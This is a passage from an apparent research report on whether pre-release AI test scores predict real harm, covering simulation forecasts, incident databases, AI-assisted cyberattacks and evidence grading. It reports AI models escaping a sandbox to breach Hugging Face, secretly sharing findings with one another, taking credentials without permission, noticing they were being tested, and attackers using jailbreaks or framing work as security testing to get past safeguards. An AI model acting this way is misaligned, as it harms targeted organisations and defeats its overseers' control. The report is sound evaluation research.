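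For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall as for GPT-5.5. It expected sexual content that breaks its rules to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad replies about mental health to fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Only these two changes passed OpenAI's statistical test. The test was lenient and would flag about one category in ten even if nothing had changed.

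OpenAI now simulates both the old and new models and compares the two simulated rates, so that a fault affecting both should largely cancel out. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was only a factor of 1.2. This suggests that the simulation has become more realistic, but the check covered only disallowed content, not calculator hacking, where the earlier error was largest.

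Agents are harder to simulate because their behavior depends on files, websites and other systems that change, and an unreleased model could do damage if it used the real ones. OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. In a test of the method, a model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time with an early version of the method, but 49.5% of the time with all the improvements, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

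In September 2026, OpenAI used this approach to simulate GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's actions as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect them and would strongly object, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same tasks. In one case, Astra was looking into duplicate notifications when it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without clear permission. Although Astra had fewer serious actions flagged, the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for login credentials.

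Such actions are closer to harm than most bad chat replies, because in real use they would have breached security. The difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. However, OpenAI published these figures on the day it released Astra, so it had not yet checked this forecast against use after release. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognized the test.

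### What a rate of bad replies leaves out

Deployment simulation supplies much of what a paired record needs, including the model version, the period and a count of outcomes. But the outcome is a reply that an AI grader marks as bad. Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, agreement between them doesn't show that the grader is right. If it misses half of all harassing replies, a forecast of 20 per 100,000 will match an observed rate of 20 even though the true rate is 40. OpenAI had, however, validated its graders before this study.

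How directly a bad reply leads to harm depends on the category. A reply that encourages the delusions of someone in a manic episode may itself do harm, while a bad reply to someone who asks for help with a violent crime is only one step towards harm. The method mainly covers part of the third of the five links between a test score and harm: whether people who ask for harmful help can get it. It doesn't measure whether the help is any good.

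A forecast of how many bad replies models will give can be exactly right and still rank the models in the wrong order of danger. In an invented example, one model gives 20 bad replies per 100,000, all of which repeat common knowledge. A second model gives only 10, but one of them solves a problem that had stopped a capable attacker. An accurate forecast would rank the first model as worse, although the second is more dangerous.

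None of the 20 categories in the main study specifically covers biological weapons or cyberattacks. The WildChat study lists biological risk as a category but doesn't discuss how well the method predicted it. Even if both studies had measured these dangers, they would have included few cases, because would-be attackers are so rare. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose 100 would-be attackers each have 50 relevant conversations in the time ChatGPT handles ten billion. That is one conversation in two million, so a random sample of 700,000 would have about a 70% chance of containing none.

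The real chance of missing them is probably higher, because the main study left out temporary chats, business accounts, API use, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Someone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or opt out. The study also replayed only one reply at a time, whereas a determined attacker would rephrase a refused request and try again.

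Under GRADE, the evidence could support low certainty that the simulation roughly estimates how often a GPT-5-series model will produce replies that the grader marks as bad. The certainty for a claim about serious harm would be very low, because the study measured a different outcome in a population with hardly any attackers.

Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could learn more about rare events by deliberately sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then giving each of them less weight when calculating the overall rate. If they sampled suspicious conversations 100 times as often as others, each would count for a hundredth as much. This would give better estimates of rare misbehavior for the same amount of computing. It would not help with requests that nobody has made yet, and if a new model is the first that can help with some kind of attack, the old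 conversations may contain no requests for it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after such a jump in ability. They recommend other tests for these dangers, and OpenAI likewise continues to use red-team evaluations.

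## Incidents, misuse reports and near misses

Deployment simulation works because bad replies are common enough to appear in a random sample. Serious harms are too rare for that, so most of what researchers know about them comes from individual events that someone noticed and reported. SecureBio's hierarchy puts such events in its top tier, but their records are patchy.

### Incident databases

Anyone can submit a report of harm involving AI to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which reports to publish. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of its top contributors come from civil society. Such databases lack industry and government backing, and their entries often omit the details people would need in order to learn from an accident.

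The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that labels events automatically. Its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) covers a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and classes it as an incident that harmed property and reputation. The explanation, written by an AI system, attributes the incident to an AI system's "malfunction or misuse" without specifying which. The entry dates from July 20, a day before the public learned whose models were responsible, so readers that day could not have matched the incident to a model's test scores.

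MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports in the AI Incident Database by type and severity. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that, as a first step in checking how reliable this is, two experts independently classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the European Union's AI Act, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

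The experts then settled their differences, and eight language models classified the same incidents. Several matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on severity, though that level was low. On the AI Act levels, four of the eight agreed with the experts less than expected by chance. With better instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on everything, but the team had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger study in which it will hold back some incidents for checking.

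Anyone validating a dangerous-capability test would most want to know how severe incidents were, and unreliable severity ratings make real relationships look weaker. If 0.31 is roughly the reliability of a single rating, a true correlation of 0.6 between test scores and severity would appear as about 0.33 when measured across individual incidents.

### Reports from AI companies and security firms

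AI companies publish accounts of misuse they have caught. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes one from November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing, then used it against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

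That percentage is a share of the work and doesn't measure how much of the harm would have happened without Claude. A state-backed group may have had people who could do the same work more slowly. Reports like this also cover only what a company catches on its own service, so they miss attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

Security firms see attacks from the victims' side. Many of the AI-assisted attacks they describe since August 2026 have involved ARTEX, a free program that connects to a language model of the user's choice and carries out much of an intrusion. Its author released it in July for authorized security testing and withdrew it in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate. In one campaign, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights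 Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

Even the size of an attack depends on who is counting and how. The security firm CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives about 140 compromised organizations, including those where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The success rate is therefore under 5% or about 70%, depending on which count is used.

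Infosecurity Magazine also describes an attack on a backup service that gave access to more than 2,250 of its customers, but according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, this number counts attempts to sign in, not confirmed breaches. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents operating on its decoy systems but could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

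None of these reports could serve as a paired outcome record. CrowdStrike could not identify one of the two models that Vapor Panda used, and the FBI names a family of models without giving versions. Without a version, nobody can look up a test score. The number of uses is also missing. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November, but nobody knows how many belonged to criminals. Most accounts describe what the AI did but do not try to establish what the attackers would have managed without it.

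### How counts rise without more danger

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model contributes to one harmful incident per million uses. If use doubles, so does the number of incidents. If investigators also start recognizing AI's part in 40% of incidents instead of 20%, the recorded number doubles again. The database then shows four times as many incidents, although the risk per use has not changed.

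CrowdStrike's figures may partly reflect something similar. TechRadar's *This is an AI arms race* quotes its finding that attackers who use AI increased their operations by 89% in a year. A later CrowdStrike report, covered in Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026), put the rise in all intrusions at about 4%. The reports cover different periods, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but an invented example shows how both could be true. Suppose total intrusions rose from 1,000 to 1,040 in a year, while those involving AI rose from 100 to 189. Intrusions without AI would have fallen from 900 to 851, and more than half the growth in AI-assisted attacks could have come from attackers who changed tools.

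The monthly figures are stronger evidence of a rise. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. Much of this rise is probably real, because ARTEX was spreading quickly at the time, though some may reflect investigators learning to recognize its traces. CrowdStrike (2026) also reports that security leads (alerts for an analyst to check) set off by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those set off by people. This is weaker evidence, because one intrusion by an agent may well set off more alerts than one by a person. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers estimates that a human hacker runs up to 40 commands an hour and ARTEX more than 1,500.

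A nearly flat total doesn't show that AI is harmless either. It counts intrusions, not the damage they do, and defenders use AI too. Some changes also have little to do with what cyber tests measure. For example, a test of how well a model finds software flaws would not have forecast the 134% rise between 2024 and 2025 in intrusions that began with a phone call, in which the attacker typically pretends to be from IT support.

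### Models that broke into real companies during tests

The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved no criminals. In July, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking tasks. OpenAI was running them on the tasks with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to have no internet access, but they found a way out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the models' actions to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

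The harm was real but limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had to rebuild the affected machines but found no tampering with its public models and software. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, agents gained full control of a research cluster but did not affect customer data.

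Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through monitoring that uses language models to sort security alerts. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant.

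The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

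The earliest of these incidents dated from April. When Anthropic contacted the organizations in late July, the two it reached had noticed nothing. An outside count of such incidents would therefore have been zero for about three months, and it changed only because the company that held the logs reviewed them.

The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence of ability. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its first statement that the abilities AISI had measured in simulations apply in real settings. The breach is also unusually easy to attribute to the models, even without a comparison group, because no person had planned to attack Hugging Face and it would not have happened without them. The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence of ability, because the models got in with basic methods such as trying weak passwords.

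The breach is harder to connect with a test score. Tests normally score one agent working alone, but these agents could do more together because they secretly shared discoveries through an improvised message board. Some also used enormous amounts of computing. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they misunderstood how OpenAI had set up the grader and believed it would reject the answers they already had. OpenAI notes that the effort did not improve their scores, so the ExploitGym results alone would not have revealed the most dangerous thing the models did.

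The incidents are much weaker evidence about likelihood. Anthropic at least gives the total number of runs, and six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Four of the six were runs of the same test that affected the same organization, so counting three events is safer. That gives about two per 100,000 runs, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.2.

AISI had a similar problem in late July, when it tested seven models on simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's rate of 8% of runs is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two are not directly comparable because AISI counted any unsanctioned action while Anthropic counted only break-ins, and the tests gave the models different tasks and access. Neither rate is an estimate for ordinary use.

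OpenAI's follow-up work suggests that the conditions mattered a great deal. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never received a correct answer from any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a new test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is reassuring, but the number of incidents also depends on the starting rate and the number of tasks. If the rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a million such tasks would still produce about ten incidents.

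A model's willingness to stop matters as well as its ability. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest Anthropic model in these incidents, carried on after recognizing that its target was real. The newest, a research model, stopped when it realized its target was real. Anthropic doesn't draw strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. If the pattern held, though, ranking the models by ability alone would give the wrong order of risk for this kind of accident.

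### Cyber scores set beside cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the best place to look for a link between scores and outcomes, because both tests and real events are far more numerous than in biology. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, rates models by the length of hacking task they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend implied.

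| Period | Test results | Documented event | Models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Task length doubling every 8 months | Espionage against about 30 targets | Claude |
| First half of 2026 and July | Doubling every 4.7 months or faster | Breach of Hugging Face | Unreleased OpenAI model, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August to November 2026 | After early tests, OpenAI can't rule out that GPT-6 Astra is at its Critical level in cybersecurity | ARTEX campaigns | Mostly DeepSeek Flash models |

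Anyone who followed the scores would have been right to expect more serious AI-driven attacks in 2026 than in 2025. AISI wrote in a May post that the pace of change pointed to a growing potential for real risks, and the Hugging Face breach came two months later. This is only weak evidence that the scores predict harm, because scores and attacks could both rise in the same year without one predicting the other. AISI also warned that its results don't show how models would perform against defended systems.

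The scores were a much worse guide to which models attackers would use. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap, capable enough and had no observable guardrails when users presented the work as security testing. AISI had judged a different DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. A ranking by score would have made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 the most likely choices. Their safeguards may be why they don't appear more often in these attacks. If so, this is another case where precautions hid what would have happened without them. Either way, price and guardrails seem to have mattered more than the last few months of progress in ability.

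Low scores would have been misleading too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the autumn of 2025, around the time of the espionage case. AISI later estimated that the model, with a limited computing budget, could reliably complete only tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. A model this limited could still help attack 30 organizations if a person picked the targets, stepped in at the difficult points and strung many short tasks together. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, a Google researcher said in the autumn of 2026 that there was still no evidence of hacking without a human in the loop. The July breaches are a partial exception, though no attacker started them. A threshold based on what a model can do on its own would have missed most of the misuse so far.

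GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to providing a real check on a published rating. OpenAI had rated it High in cybersecurity, not Critical. A Critical rating requires a model to defeat many hardened critical systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. The Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly contradict the High rating, because the research model carried out most of the attack and Hugging Face is only one company. The research model had no published score, so outsiders had nothing to warn them.

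*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the simulated company network that AISI built as its hardest test, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had already taken part in a real breach. Failure on a hard test is poor evidence that a model can't contribute to harm, since most real networks are easier to attack.

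The newer models' success also calls for caution, partly because a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He adds, however, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

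Investigators could at least treat this result as a forecast. If lack of ability holds attackers back, break-ins at well-defended organizations should become more common once a model as good as GPT-6 Astra is available without strong safeguards. A lag of about five months, like DeepSeek's, would make such a model available in early 2027. That date is very uncertain, because AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the most recent jumps so quickly. Investigators could still decide now what evidence would show the forecast to be right or wrong.

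### What the AI added to one break-in

One of Vapor Panda's victims was a Greek government body. The operator gave an AI agent a 2022 file from the organization's mail server, containing access keys that the organization had apparently never changed. The agent used these keys and some other leaked access details to read employees' email and reach the internal network. DeepSeek supplied most of the AI used in the campaign.

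The operator could quite possibly have done this without AI, since getting the keys was the hard part and the operator already had them. But a file from 2022 may have sat unused because nobody had time to go through it. CrowdStrike's account can't establish whether the operator needed AI, and logs probably couldn't either.

The answer may be different for the whole campaign. Attacking more than 200 organizations in 11 days means starting on about 18 a day, which would take a large team if people typed every command. In a hypothetical case where AI let a group break into 30 organizations in the time it would otherwise have needed for 20, 10 of the 30 breaches would be due to AI, but a victim's records might not show whether its breach was one of those 10. Similarly, epidemiologists can estimate what share of lung cancers smoking causes without being able to prove what caused a particular patient's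 cancer.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to compare what attackers could do with it against what they could do with other available models. ARTEX works with models from many companies, so Vapor Panda could have used another if DeepSeek's had not been available. Any single model may therefore have added little to the campaign, even if AI as a whole added a great deal.

One way investigators can look for AI's effect is to compare a group with its own past. CrowdStrike has followed Vapor Panda since 2021 and had never seen it use AI tools for intrusions before October 2026. Its targets then expanded to include drug, semiconductor and nuclear organizations. This suggests that AI gave the group more capacity, though new orders or new staff could also explain the change. Comparing it with similar groups that had not yet adopted AI would help separate these explanations.

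Another way is to time the steps within one attack. The security company Kaspersky described intruders who broke into a network by hand, spent about a day looking around and then went quiet for two weeks. Once they installed an AI agent, they controlled administrator accounts within three to four days. The AI had no part in the break-in, so it could only have affected the later steps.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that testers first ask what a particular attacker already has and which remaining obstacle the model weakens. In the Greek case, the attacker already had access and mainly lacked labor. A cyber test of whether a model can discover unknown flaws would not have measured the help this attacker got from the model.

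### Duties to report incidents

Better records could come from the law. Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only four jurisdictions had made incident reporting compulsory specifically for general-purpose AI:

- **California.** The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report certain safety and security incidents to the state. It also creates a hotline for the public.
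- **The European Union.** The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national regulators. In November 2025 this duty was not yet in operation.
- **China.** Rules from 2023 require companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems.
- **South Korea** has also adopted a mandate.

California's reports would be the easiest to match to test results, because the developers who must file them also tend to publish scores. If a report named the exact model version and the date, matching it to a score would take minutes. The state would still need to ask developers how many people used the model and which safeguards were on, which they know for the models they host. China's reports are much less useful here because they cover what a model wrote, not what happened afterwards.

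A reporting duty on developers would also miss much of the misuse of 2026. The evidence about ARTEX, for example, came from victims, security firms and the FBI. Wei and Heim recommend several reporting channels for such cases and cite pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centers, laboratories and state governments contribute information about injuries. The equivalent for AI-assisted attacks would be to ask whether AI was used on the forms that victims already fill in after an attack, although many victims would not know.

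Near misses need different treatment, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim note that this is why few reporting systems work both for punishing mistakes and for learning from them. They describe how the US aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which has no power over airlines and can guarantee that reporters stay anonymous.

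Incident reports are harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. An airline pilot's report can name the type of aircraft without identifying the pilot, but a report that names Claude identifies the company that makes it, and a report that leaves out the model's name can't be matched to the model's test scores. A body without the power to punish could keep the names confidential, match incidents to scores itself and publish only the combined results, much as the group behind EPSS does with its sensor data.

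## Grading three claims step by step

Until somebody matches incidents to scores in this way, anyone who wants to know whether a score predicts harm has to combine partial evidence from tests, trials, forecasts and incidents. GRADE's procedure, which sets a starting level and then lowers or raises it for stated reasons, can help with this. It works on claims, so here are three to try it on:

- A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test predicts that novices can make a dangerous virus.
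- A high score on cyberattack tests predicts more or worse real intrusions.
- A measure of bad replies taken before release predicts how often the model will give them in use.

The grades below are original to this report. No GRADE panel has reviewed them, and they apply the system beyond the medical treatments it was designed for. Another careful grader could reasonably rate any of the claims one level higher or lower.

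### The virology claim, link by link

The virology claim above is too vague to grade. "Can" might refer to one novice in a thousand or to half of them, and the claim doesn't specify what novices could do without the model. A more precise version is that at least twice as many novices will make a dangerous virus with a model that outscores virologists on the test as with only the internet. This version covers making the virus, not deaths from it. A claim about deaths could not get a higher grade, because someone would also have to want to release the virus and succeed.

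| Link | Best evidence | Starting level | Changes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score reflects real knowledge of laboratory virology | Models' results on questions written by virologists | High | Down one for indirectness | Moderate |
| That knowledge at least doubles novices' success in the laboratory | Active Site's randomized trial | High | Down two for imprecision and one for indirectness | Very low |
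| Novices get the help in spite of safeguards | Tests of refusals and of ways around them | Low | None | Low |
| The gain carries over to a dangerous virus | Expert judgment, and the same trial's results with a harmless virus | Low | Down one for indirectness | Very low |
| Few novices would succeed without the model | The trial's internet-only group | High | Down one for indirectness | Moderate |

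Two of the links start at high without a randomized comparison because each requires measuring only one thing, so hidden differences between groups don't matter. For one link, five of the 76 people in the internet-only group completed the core tasks, so the true share is probably between 2% and 15%, which leaves the model plenty of room to make a difference. That link drops a level because the volunteers had eight weeks and worked with a harmless virus. The link from score to knowledge also drops a level because the test questions supply the relevant details, while a novice may not know which details to give.

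The trial is much weaker evidence that a model doubles novices' success. With only nine completions, its result is compatible with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling, so the grade falls two levels for imprecision. It falls a third level for indirectness because the models date from mid-2025 and everyone in the AI group could use the same ones. The trial therefore tested whether AI helps in general, not whether models with higher scores help more. The samples were assessed blind, which left little reason to lower the grade for bias.

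A very large effect can raise a grade only if it is on the outcome that reviewers are grading. Novices with AI showed a fourfold gain on computer-based biology problems, but this was a gain in answering questions, so it does not raise this grade.

The evidence on safeguards varies by product. GPT-5.6 Sol let about a third of high-risk biology prompts through. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that experts need significant effort to find a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. It also reports that some jailbreaks make the model much less capable. Testers did find a few jailbreaks that might work. Anthropic also expects that most of the danger would come from extended help over many exchanges, which single-prompt tests don't measure.

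### Why the weakest link limits the grade

Every link in the table has to hold for the virology claim to be true, so the whole claim gets the lowest grade of any link, which is very low. For example, if the five links had 85%, 30%, 60%, 30% and 80% chances of holding (invented numbers), the chance that they all hold would be at most 30%, and only about 4% if the links were independent. The lowest grade is therefore a generous upper limit for the whole claim. Similarly, when a recommendation depends on several critical outcomes, GRADE panels take the overall certainty from the outcome with the weakest evidence.

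The rule is useful for planning research. A trial with about 320 people in each group could raise the grade of the laboratory link by about two levels, but the overall grade would not change as long as the step from a harmless virus to a dangerous one depended on expert judgment. Nobody could ethically test that step with volunteers. If the trial found a clear effect, though, reviewers could treat it as indirect evidence about dangerous viruses, which might raise the claim's overall grade to low.

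### The cyber claim and the claim about bad replies

A chain of steps is only necessary when nobody has measured both ends together. Researchers have done this for the other two claims, though not very well for cyberattacks, so grading that evidence directly makes more sense.

| | Cyber scores and intrusions | Bad replies before and after release |
|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | When the best models' cyber scores rise, real intrusions become more numerous or more damaging | For most kinds of bad reply, the forecast is within a factor of two of the rate in use |
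| Best evidence | Test results and documented attacks from 2025 and 2026 | OpenAI's forecasts for three releases, compared with counts from ChatGPT |
| Starting level | Low, because there is no comparison group | High, because a forecast and a later count don't need one |
| Reasons to lower it | One level for bias: a free hacking tool spread at the same time, and investigators may have become better at recognizing AI | One level for bias: OpenAI's own AI grader produced both numbers, and two of the three sets of forecasts were retrospective. One level for inconsistency: the typical error was a factor of 1.5, but the worst was a factor of 21 |
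| Reasons to raise it | None | None |
| Grade | Very low | Low |

The narrower claim that leading models can break into real companies gets a higher grade. It starts at low because the evidence is a handful of uncontrolled cases, and rises to moderate because the Hugging Face breach would not have happened without the models. This grade applies only to the models' ability, not to how many intrusions to expect.

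Anthropic's records show why a model's hacking ability may not predict intrusions. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the more capable Fable and Mythos models, whose safeguards greatly limit harmful cyber work. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The difference now lies in orchestration, or how well attackers coordinate the AI's work, which a test of finding software flaws doesn't measure.

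Like other company reports, these records leave out attacks on other services, and Anthropic chose the cases in the first set because they were notable. The records are poor evidence of how common such attacks are, but they are another reason to doubt that attackers will use the highest-scoring model.

### Ranking models instead of estimating a rate

The grades change if "predicts" means only that a model with a higher score is more dangerous than one with a lower score.

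| Claim | As an amount or rate | As a ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology score and novices | Very low | Low if the scores are far apart, otherwise very low |
| Cyber score and intrusions | Very low | Very low |
| Bad replies before and after release | Low | Low |

The virology claim is stronger when it compares models, because some of the unknowns cancel out. The number of dangerous viruses that novices make in a year is the number who try, times the share who get help, times the share of those helped who succeed. If an analyst's guess about how many people try is 100 times too high, the estimate will be 100 times too high. But if two models have the same users and safeguards, that mistake affects both estimates equally, and the analyst can still rank the models correctly.

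The ranking then depends mostly on whether the higher-scoring model gives novices better help, and there is some evidence that it does. Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's other biology tests, and people also wrote better attack plans with Opus 4. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's volunteers. None of this evidence comes from a trial that compared models in a laboratory, so the grade is low at best. That grade doesn't apply to a gap of a few points on the virology test, since a software update alone changed one model's score by four points.

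The cyber claim gains nothing, because users and safeguards differ so much between models, as the ARTEX attackers' preference for cheap models showed.

The grade for the claim about bad replies also stays the same. OpenAI's simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in about three-quarters of cases, which is too few to justify more confidence in the ranking than in the rate.

### Grading the test instead of the claim

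The virology test results get a moderate grade as evidence of a model's knowledge and a very low one as evidence that the model lets novices make viruses. People who give the test a single grade, such as "good evidence", will apply the higher grade to both claims. It is also a mistake to dismiss the test as worthless because a trial found no clear effect on novices, since the trial has little bearing on whether the test measures knowledge.

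Anthropic's misuse report describes tests as evidence of capability that can't show whether anyone would use the capability to develop biological weapons. To help fill this gap, the report presents five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support such weapons. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The cases suggest demand for AI help with sensitive research, which no test could have shown. They are not evidence for the virology claim, which is about novices.

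### Reading low certainty as low risk

A very low grade means that the evidence barely supports the claim, but the danger may still be large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model raises the yearly probability of a major epidemic by one percentage point, and a 90% chance that it adds nothing. The claim that the model is dangerous is probably false. But if such an epidemic would kill a million people, the model adds an expected 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year.

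Wilson and colleagues use an example from hiring to show how uncertainty can itself increase a risk. By a common legal standard, a hiring tool is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. In their illustration, two tools both have an expected ratio of 85%, but the one with more variable results is over 60% more likely to fall below 80%. If the expected ratio is 75%, which is already unfair, more variation makes an unfair result less likely. The same reasoning applies when the uncertainty comes from weak evidence. Learning how weak the evidence is should make someone who expects a model to be fairly safe more worried, and someone who expects disaster slightly less sure of it.

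A very low grade is not a sign of high risk either. The claim that high-scoring models give novices no real help is also poorly supported, for much the same reasons. Safety is easier to establish in one respect, because it takes only one link that is known to be broken. If researchers had strong evidence that novices could not get past a product's safeguards, they could rule out novice misuse of that product without knowing anything about the other links. Researchers don't currently have evidence that strong against any of the five links.

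### The dispute over acting on weak evidence

In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, estimating a risk is separate from deciding whether it is acceptable, and the criteria for that decision are set at the outset. Grading evidence is part of estimating the risk. Many people who agree on every grade in the tables above still disagree about what to do.

One side argues that waiting for outcomes is too dangerous when the harm could be catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger as half of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early also risks locking in measures that don't work. SecureBio considers wrongly declaring a model safe far worse than wrongly declaring it dangerous. It says the harm from wrongly approving a drug is limited by comparison, and concludes that people will have to act on AI with more uncertainty than regulators accept for drugs.

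Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. A long run without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. Their main argument is that if governments refuse to require transparency until someone has shown harm, they will not get the information that could show it. Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for policies that would produce evidence and find substantial room for improvement in all seven jurisdictions they examined.

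The other side worries about burdensome restrictions based on speculation. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, because laws passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. Casper and his co-authors quote others who go further. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep to existing regulation until people understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI as meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them.

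Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 article had industry affiliations that it didn't disclose. The article now carries a note that several have unlisted affiliations. These affiliations are a reason to read the article's argument critically, but they don't refute it. The grades above partly support the argument, since a law banning models above a certain virology score would depend on a claim with very low certainty.

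The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Casper and his co-authors mainly defend rules that produce information, and the 2024 article proposes a high standard only for highly committal policy. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, write that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to speed up research. The two sides disagree mainly about expensive measures that can't wait for better evidence.

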